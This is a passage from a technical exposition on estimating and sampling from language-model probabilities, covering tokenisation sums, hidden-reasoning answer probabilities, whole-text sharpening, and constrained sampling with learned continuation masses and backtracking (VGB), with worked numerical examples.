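Moving the fixed ending to the front of the training texts has a similar problem, and not only in rare worst cases. A program can easily write two large random primes and then their product, but writing the product first and then the primes seems to require factoring. Arnon and colleagues prove this kind of limit for any one-way function f, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. No efficient left-to-right sampler without private memory can produce f(x) followed by x, even approximately, although writing x first is easy.

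Useful approximations are still possible. Systems trained to fill gaps often produce fluent text that fits the words on both sides. But Pachet and Roy stress that such a system samples from its own distribution, which may omit some valid completions or give them the wrong probabilities. Its scores therefore don't measure the original model's probabilities.

### What ordinary sampling can estimate

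Sampling still works well for common events. The program draws complete texts and records the share with the required property. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 texts are enough to estimate the property's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the length of the texts, the size of the vocabulary or the complexity of the property, as long as the program can check whether a text has the property.

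This error is additive, so the estimate is of little use for rare events. If none of the 18,445 texts has the property, its probability is below about 0.00016 with 95% confidence, but it could still be 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³⁰ or zero.

An additive error of 0.01 is fine for determining whether a model's stories usually end happily. Comparing the probabilities of two unlikely endings requires a small relative error, and ordinary samples may contain neither ending.

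### One string, many tokenisations

A fixed opening is an easy case only when it is given as tokens, but people usually supply characters. A tokeniser splits text into tokens by fixed rules. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens". The tokens "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word, and the model could generate either sequence, so the word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. "Tokens" has 52 tokenisations, and the paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷.

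Most evaluations score only the standard tokenisation. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for summing the probabilities of all tokenisations of a string, but Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard. Their proof uses a string with one "abc" for each variable of a Boolean formula and one "d" for each clause. The tokens are "a", "ab", "bc", "c" and "d", so each "abc" can split into "a" and "bc", which stands for true, or "ab" and "c", which stands for false. Each tokenisation of the whole string corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the variables.

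The model gives each "d" a probability close to 1 if the assignment satisfies its clause and close to 0 if not. Dividing the string's probability by a known factor and rounding then gives the exact number of solutions. For the five-solution formula, the string is "abcabcabcdd", and five of its eight tokenisations account for nearly all of its probability. A string whose formula has no solution is much less probable than one whose formula has a single solution, so even an estimate within 10% would show whether a solution exists, and is therefore infeasible in general. Finding the most likely tokenisation is NP-hard by a similar construction.

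#### Estimates in practice

Ordinary English text is usually far easier than these constructions. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimate the sum by importance sampling, as do Geh and colleagues. The program draws tokens from left to right, choosing each from those that match the start of the remaining text, in proportion to the model's probabilities. It then divides the model's probability for the resulting tokenisation by the probability of having drawn it, and averages these ratios over many draws.

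Suppose the string is "ab", and the model gives the token "ab" probability 0.02, the token "a" probability 0.3, and "b" after "a" probability 0.1. The string's total probability is then 0.02 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.05. The program draws the token "ab" with probability 0.02/0.32 = 1/16 and records 0.02 · 16 = 0.32. Otherwise it draws "a" and then "b", and records 0.03 · 16/15 = 0.032. The average of the recorded values approaches 0.05 over many draws, but five draws all give 0.032 about 72% of the time.

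Chirkova and colleagues found that using the full sum changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger changes for texts with long, complex words. For a text with log-probability −400, a 0.5% change is 2 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of about seven. This difference is small when comparing how well models predict text, but large when judging how likely one particular text is.

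For some exceptional words, the standard tokenisation holds less than half of the probability. Geh and colleagues found that it held 47% for " tongueless" with a leading space, while the more natural split into " tongue" and "less" held 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenisation held only 0.04%, so scoring it alone would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of 2,500. Longer generated texts are also more likely to contain non-standard tokenisations, especially if they are in code or languages other than English.

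#### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

Even continuing a fixed string of characters can go wrong if the program uses only the standard tokenisation. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 with "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the start of a proverb that ends "one-eyed man is king". The model gave the token " one", including its leading space, probability 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the tokeniser made it a separate token, and the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

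To get the right answer, the program must add up the probabilities of all token sequences whose characters begin with the prompt, including those whose last token extends beyond it. The number of these sequences can grow exponentially with the prompt's length, but Vieira and colleagues found that keeping only a small number of the most probable ones gave accurate next-character probabilities on four public models. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to other units, such as words.

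The same issue arises when a clone and its target use different vocabularies, because their next-token probabilities refer to different tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives methods for converting probabilities between vocabularies. If the vocabularies match and the target returns the tokens it generated, the clone can score exactly those tokens. The result is the probability of one tokenisation, which may be the right quantity for comparing the two models but is only a lower bound on the probability of the visible text.

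### Answers after hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning traces it could have written:

P(answer) = Σ P(trace) · P(answer | trace).

The formula model shows why this sum can be hard to compute. Suppose the trace consists of m random bits, and the model answers "yes" if they satisfy the formula and "no" otherwise. The probability of "yes" is N/2ᵐ, where N is the number of satisfying assignments. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, and no efficient general method can approximate it within a constant factor unless NP = RP. A user who sees only the answer "yes" cannot find its probability by scoring that word, even with full access to the model.

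The simplest estimator draws many traces and counts how often each answer appears. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studies self-consistency, a common use of such samples that returns the most frequent answer. This requires only a correct ranking of the leading answers. If the two most probable answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, about 270 traces are enough to rank them correctly 97.5% of the time.

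If the program can read the next-token probabilities after each trace, it can average the answer's probability instead of counting answers. If the answer "12" has probability 0.9, 0.2 and 0.001 after three sampled traces, the estimate is 0.367, regardless of which answers the model gave in those runs. This helps when an answer has a small probability after most traces. But if nearly all its probability comes from a few rare traces, the program will usually miss them, and the estimate will be far too low.

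A developer who says that a clone "evaluates answers" could therefore mean several things. A clone that imitates both the target's reasoning and its answers gives the exact probability of a trace followed by an answer, but only an estimate for the answer alone. A clone trained only on questions and final answers gives its own exact probability for an answer directly, but to match the target's probability, its network has to approximate the sum over all traces without writing any of them.

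### Sharpening whole texts and sharpening tokens

Another sum arises when someone wants a model to favour its more probable texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each whole text to a power α greater than 1, then divides by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering the temperature to 1/α is different because it sharpens and rescales each row of next-token probabilities separately.

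Suppose a model starts with a with probability 0.4 and then always writes c. Otherwise it starts with b and then writes d, e or f with equal probability, so each of these three texts has probability 0.2. For α = 2, the two methods give:

| Text | Original | Whole text squared and rescaled | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| b d | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| b e | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
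| b f | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Whole-text sharpening favours "a c" because it is the most probable text. Lowering the temperature favours b because it is the more probable first token, even though b's probability is then divided among three continuations.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions agree only if the product of the rescaling factors along a text's path is the same for every text. In the example, this product is 0.52 for the text that begins with *a* and 0.52/3 for the others.

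*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs two-token examples in which the total variation distance between the distributions produced by whole-text sharpening and low-temperature sampling is as close to 1 as desired. For instance, if the first token is ten times as likely to be *b* as *a*, and *b* has 10,000 equally likely continuations while *a* has one, then with α = 2, texts that begin with *a* have a total probability of 99% under whole-text sharpening and 1% at temperature 0.5.

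Under whole-text sharpening, a clone can compare two texts exactly, because the same constant divides both of their scores, but it can't generally find either probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes that each next-token probability requires a sum over all future completions. The formula model shows how hard this can be. For α = 2, the constant is

(2ᵐ + N)/(2 · 4ᵐ),

so computing it would reveal the number of solutions. As α grows, the sharpened distribution concentrates on the most probable text, and finding that text is NP-hard. Lowering the temperature towards zero only makes the model choose the likeliest token at each step. In the table's example, this produces a text with probability 0.2 and misses the one with probability 0.4.

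Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that samplers for the sharpened whole-text distribution did not reach it with realistic amounts of computation. One method kept 64 partial texts at a time, but by the end of a run they shared only six distinct prefixes. A simpler procedure that repeatedly kept the most probable partial texts achieved most of the accuracy gains. Better answers from such a sampler are therefore weak evidence that its outputs follow the sharpened distribution.

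Sharpening whole texts can also change which answer is most probable. Suppose that in the table's example "a c" is a reasoning trace that leads to a wrong answer, and the other three texts lead to the correct one. The correct answer initially has a probability of 60%. Squaring the traces' probabilities lowers this to 43%, whereas squaring the answers' probabilities would raise it to 69%. Yang and colleagues applied whole-text sharpening with α = 4 before self-consistency on nine combinations of models and benchmarks. Accuracy fell in seven of them, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

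## Sampling under a constraint with estimated continuation masses

To make a language model generate only texts with a required property, a program can adjust its next-token probabilities. Let p(a | w) be the model's probability for token a after the prefix w, and let V(w) be the continuation mass of w. By the rule from the previous section, the correct probability of a is

p(a | w) · V(wa)/V(w).

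The program multiplies each possible next token's probability by the continuation mass after that token, then divides by V(w). The results sum to 1 because V(w) is the average of V(wa) over the model's next tokens. Over a whole text the continuation masses cancel, as the extension counts did in the descent with a counter. A text y with the property therefore has probability p(y)/V(empty), where V(empty) is the continuation mass at the start, and all other texts have probability zero.

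This is sampling with a counter again, with the continuation mass V in place of the count. If the model writes fair random bits and the property is that they solve the five-solution formula, V is 5/8 at the start and 3/4 after a 1. The first bit should therefore be 1 with probability 1/2 · (3/4)/(5/8) = 3/5, as in the table of extension counts. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, V is a value function, the average reward from a given point on. The rule also works for graded rewards. If V(w) is the average reward of the texts that continue w, the program draws each text with probability proportional to its original probability times its reward.

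Computing V exactly is intractable in general, as the previous section explained, so practical methods avoid it or approximate it.

### Masking dead ends

The crudest approximation sets V to 1 if the prefix can still lead to a text with the property and to 0 if it can't. The program then removes the forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With fair bits and the five-solution formula, this is the fair-coin program from the first section, which gives three solutions probability 1/4 and the other two 1/8. Its output starts with 0 half the time, although only two of the five solutions do.

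The total variation distance is 0.15 for one copy of the formula and grows with the length of the text. It is 0.39 for ten copies on separate variables and about 0.9 for a hundred.

In practice, a mask often checks only what the model has already written, so it can't detect dead ends in advance. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, for a sentence without the letter "e" and masked every token that contained one. One output included "two hamburgars" because the mask ruled out the usual spelling after the model had started the word. The exact rule would have made such a start less likely, because few of the model's likely continuations from there avoid an "e". Masking can also stall when the model gives almost all its probability to forbidden tokens, and one 16-token output took 148,251 steps.

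### Rejecting whole texts

The program can instead generate complete texts from the unmodified model and keep the first one that has the property. This samples from exactly the right distribution, but it takes 1/V(empty) texts on average. In the letter task, only 6 of 10,000 unmasked outputs met the requirements, so each success would take about 1,700 attempts.

The computation required usually grows exponentially with length. If a third of the tokens at every position break the rule, a valid text of 32 tokens takes about 430,000 attempts, and one of 100 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that can only score complete texts requires computation of this order in the worst case. A faster program needs information about partial texts.

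### Learning the continuation mass

One source of such information is a neural network trained to estimate V. The developer generates many texts with the model, labels each 1 if it has the property and 0 if not, and trains the network to predict the label from a prefix of the text. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is V, the share of continuations that have the property. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the estimates should therefore approach V.

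Generation then takes one step per token, but the program needs an estimate for every candidate token. For large vocabularies, Rohatgi and colleagues draw 32 candidates from the model and choose one with probability proportional to its estimate.

Always choosing the candidates with the highest estimates, instead of sampling, can fail even when the estimates are exact. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, each text is a string of H random bits. A text that starts with 0 has reward 1 if its second half is all zeros and reward 0 otherwise, while every text that starts with 1 has a tiny reward. The average reward is higher after 1, so a search that keeps only the prefixes with the highest estimates soon drops every text that starts with 0, unless it keeps exponentially many prefixes. Sampling by the exact rule produces a text with reward 1 a third of the time.

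### Surrogates that can look ahead exactly

A developer can train a simpler model to imitate the language model, then compute continuation masses exactly in the simpler model instead of learning V for one property. A common choice is the hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token from each.

Suppose the text must end in "world", and the surrogate has two hidden states. State A emits "world" with probability 0.1 and is followed by A again with probability 0.9. State B emits it with probability 0.01 and is followed by B again with probability 0.8. One position before the end, the continuation masses are

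- from A: 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.091
- from B: 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.028

The same calculation gives the values for each earlier position. None of them depends on the prefix, so the program can compute and store them before it starts generating. During generation, it only has to estimate how likely each hidden state is. If A has probability 0.7 one position before the end, the continuation mass there is 0.7 · 0.091 + 0.3 · 0.028, or about 0.072. The same surrogate works for many other properties, such as containing a given word, without further training.

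Hidden Markov models often retain too little information about the prefix. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one the prefix "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its next-token probabilities hardly changed, although "season" is much more likely to follow when the prefix mentions a coach. Their method, LTLA, uses the language model's internal vectors to predict the hidden state and leaves the rest of the surrogate unchanged, so the stored values remain valid. This reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, by 10–15% compared with standard surrogates. Generation took only 14% longer, and every output met the word constraints.

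That last result is a poor measure of the surrogate's accuracy. A surrogate ensures valid outputs if it gives zero mass to impossible continuations and positive mass to all others, even if its estimates are otherwise poor.

When a neural classifier judges a property such as politeness, its score doesn't break down into contributions from single tokens, so this backward calculation isn't available. Ahmed and colleagues instead build a small surrogate around one sampled continuation. It treats the tokens at different positions as independent and replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, which makes the average score easy to compute. More than 95% of their outputs had the target property. However, the estimate may be poor if the property depends on continuations very different from the sampled one.

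| Method | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text rejection | 1/V(empty) complete texts on average | No accepted text within the budget |
| Masking | A check of each candidate token | Dead ends, strange wording, or valid texts with the wrong frequencies |
| Learned estimate | Training for each property, then an estimate for each candidate token | Invalid texts, or valid texts with the wrong frequencies |
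| Tractable surrogate | Training for each language model, then one backward calculation per property | Valid texts with the wrong frequencies |

### Detecting the wrong frequencies

A program that chooses tokens one at a time can test its own output frequencies. It knows the probability of each choice it made, so it can compute the probability q(y) with which it produces a text y. If it followed the exact rule, the ratio p(y)/q(y) would be V(empty) for every valid text, so differences between the ratios of its outputs reveal a bias. With masking on the five-solution formula, the ratio is 1/2 for the three solutions that appear too often and 1 for the other two. Its average over the program's outputs is

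3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1 = 5/8,

which is the correct value of V(empty).

The program can also correct the bias by accepting each output with probability proportional to its ratio, as the 1986 filter does. But the ratios can vary enormously for long texts. With a hundred copies of the formula, the filter would accept about 4 outputs in 10²¹, no better than whole-text rejection.

### How errors grow with length

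Learned estimates are usually more accurate than a mask, but their errors also accumulate. In the three-letter example by Rohatgi and colleagues (see "Drawing a random solution with a counter"), valid texts contain only a and b. The estimates are too high by a factor of 1 + ε after every a, so the program picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

For ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.524. Over H letters, the excess of a's grows like εH and the standard deviation of their number grows like √H, so the total variation distance grows like ε√H. The distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

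These errors accumulate because the estimates are inconsistent with each other. If the estimate for every prefix were exactly the average of the estimates after each possible next token, the estimates would be the true continuation masses for a slightly different reward, and the program would sample exactly from that reward's distribution. If every estimate were also within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the probability of every text would be within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its correct value, whatever the text's length. A clone trained directly on the conditioned distribution is consistent in this way, but a network that estimates V separately for each prefix generally is not.

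Estimates can also fail to reflect a mistake until more text has been written. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this with strings made of short blocks of bits. The model writes random bits, except that the last bit of each block is the parity of the others, and this bit must be 0. Just before the last bit, an accurate estimate requires computing the parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Once the last bit is written, a mistake is obvious. A program that only moves forward can't go back to fix it, so with eight blocks it avoids all mistakes only about once in 256 attempts.

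### Adding backtracking

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, lets the program delete its latest token. Rohatgi and colleagues obtained it by extending the Sinclair–Jerrum walk to texts with unequal probabilities. Write V̂ for the estimate of V. At a prefix w, the program either stays where it is, with probability 1/2, or moves according to these weights:

- to add the token a: p(a | w) · V̂(wa)
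- to delete the last token: V̂(w)

At the empty prefix it can only add a token, and at a complete text it can only delete one.

If the estimates were exact, V(w) would equal the total weight of all the ways to add a token, so the walk would be equally likely to go forward and back. Suppose instead that V̂(w) is 0.3, and the next token is either a, with probability 0.6 and an estimate of 0.1 once it is added, or b, with probability 0.4 and an estimate of 0.2. The weights for adding a token are 0.06 and 0.08, so when the walk moves, it goes back with probability 0.3/0.44, or 68%. The estimate for w was too high relative to the estimates one token later, and the walk corrects for this by going back from w more often. In the parity task, the walk can delete the last few bits of a bad block instead of starting again. On this task, VGB found valid strings faster than the forward-only program, even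 in wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with the length of the strings.

If a program can score complete texts exactly, errors at intermediate prefixes change how long the walk spends at complete texts but not their relative frequencies, as in the original walk. If every estimate at an intermediate prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, a run needs on the order of (1 + ε)⁴H² steps, up to logarithmic factors, for texts of H tokens. The run ends at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and the complete texts then follow the conditioned distribution as closely as desired. The error ε doesn't have to shrink as the texts get longer. Restarting whenever a run ends at an incomplete text brings the total to about H³ steps, but making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces this to about H².

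For 17 tokens and estimates within a factor of 1.5, each run has at least a 1 in 204 chance of ending at a complete text. With the proof's constants, guaranteeing a total variation distance of at most 0.1 takes about a million steps per run. Rohatgi and colleagues used far fewer in their experiments because they stopped at the first complete text. Stopping there can bias the output, as Sinclair warned about the original walk, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments.

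VGB gives samples from the conditioned distribution but not their probabilities. Many paths lead to the same text, so it can't multiply the probabilities of its choices to get q(y). It can still compare two valid texts, because their probabilities have the same ratio as under the original model, but computing either probability requires V(empty).

### Errors that are small only on average

A trained network may be accurate for most prefixes and badly wrong for a few. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also analyse estimates whose errors are bounded only on average. They assume that, at each prefix length, the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ over prefixes drawn from the conditioned distribution are both at most 1 + ε. This analysis doesn't require exact scores for complete texts.

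The guarantee is much weaker, and the number of steps rises to the order of H⁵. Except for texts with a total probability of at most δ under the conditioned distribution, VGB produces each text with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its correct probability. For 17 tokens, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a text could therefore appear about 18,000 times less often than it should. The guarantee can be enough for finding a good text by drawing many samples and keeping the best, but it gives almost no information about how often each text should appear.

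Even this assumption is stronger than what training normally provides. The network is trained on the original model's texts, so its errors are small on average over those texts rather than over texts with the required property. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which all rewarded texts of H bits begin with H/2 zeros, and one hidden ending has a far higher reward than the others. A model that generates fair random bits almost never begins with H/2 zeros, so the estimates can omit the hidden ending with an average error of only 2^(−H/2). But the text with that ending has at least half of the conditioned probability, and no sampler can reliably find it from the estimates alone.

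### Experiments with brackets and Python tests

For their main test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of 32 correctly nested brackets, about 80% square and 20% round. They then gave it the first 16 symbols of a string, all round brackets. The model had rarely seen such beginnings, and only 2.8% of its completions were correct. They trained networks on 10,000 of these completions to estimate V and drew 3,000 completions with each method, without a final check for correctness. Each completion had 17 tokens, including the end marker.

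| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Only VGB and its variant with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, combined high accuracy with the full variety of completions. But VGB took 23 times as many steps as token-by-token reweighting. If any correct completion will do, reweighting followed by a final check takes far fewer steps, about 29 per correct completion.

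VGB is more useful when the frequencies matter. In a second bracket experiment, all methods used a final check, and Rohatgi and colleagues compared the positions of the opening brackets with those in correctly conditioned samples. Over 12 difficult beginnings, the average error was 0.39 for reweighting and 0.25 for VGB, and VGB did better on every one. The momentum variant was about as inaccurate as reweighting. VGB took 416 steps on average, while whole-text rejection, which has no such error, took 604, so VGB saved only about a third of the steps at this length. It should save much more on longer texts, because the number of steps rejection needs grows exponentially with length.

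In the other main test, Qwen-2.5-0.5B was given a Python function that appends an item to a list and had to write one valid test case for it in at most 32 tokens. A small network estimated V from the model's internal vectors, and a parser checked the finished test cases. Rohatgi and colleagues collected 1,000 valid test cases per method and compared the lengths of the lists in them with those in correctly conditioned samples. The average error was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for reweighting, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the lists and on the number of different test cases.

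The accuracy advantage on this task disappeared when the network received only the internal vector for the latest token instead of an average over all generated tokens. Backtracking therefore helps only if the estimates can reveal earlier mistakes.

### Later work on cost and early mistakes

Hayes and Sinclair asked in 2010 whether any method could sample strings of n symbols with fewer than about n² queries to an approximate counter. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) proved in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that none can in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, even if the estimates are within a constant factor of the true counts and the output distribution may be at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the target. The backtracking walk is therefore close to optimal. With an exact counter, n queries are enough, so constant-factor errors raise the number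 of queries per symbol from one to about n.

Some of the queries can run in parallel. Particle methods keep many partial texts at once, extend each by one token, and replace the texts that have low estimates with copies of those that have high ones. Golowich and colleagues cite recent proofs that such methods also need about n² queries in total but can run them in about n rounds.

Sampling can take fewer queries if the program knows more about the target. Golowich and colleagues show that fewer than n² queries are enough if the conditioned distribution belongs to a known family with at most e^(o(n²)) members, so the logarithm of the family's size grows more slowly than n². They offer this as a simple theory of test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights while working on a single problem. The queries then help identify the right distribution in the family as well as guide one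 walk.

A left-to-right walk is also slow to fix early mistakes. If a string of 32 brackets starts with a closing bracket, no continuation is valid, and the walk must delete the whole string to fix the first symbol. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) extends the method to models that can generate symbols in any order, so the walk can erase and refill any position. In the paper's tests on repairing invalid bracket strings, this version reached almost perfect accuracy with far fewer moves than the left-to-right one. On Sudoku puzzles, it also did better than generating several complete outputs and keeping the best.

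With the original weights, this walk would spend almost all its time among half-finished texts. In a text with 100 positions, for example, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 to fill but only one way to fill all 100. Jeon and colleagues therefore rescale the weights according to the number of filled positions and prove that the walk then needs only about n² steps. Their proof assumes that the model's predictions for different positions all come from one distribution, which a trained any-order model doesn't guarantee.
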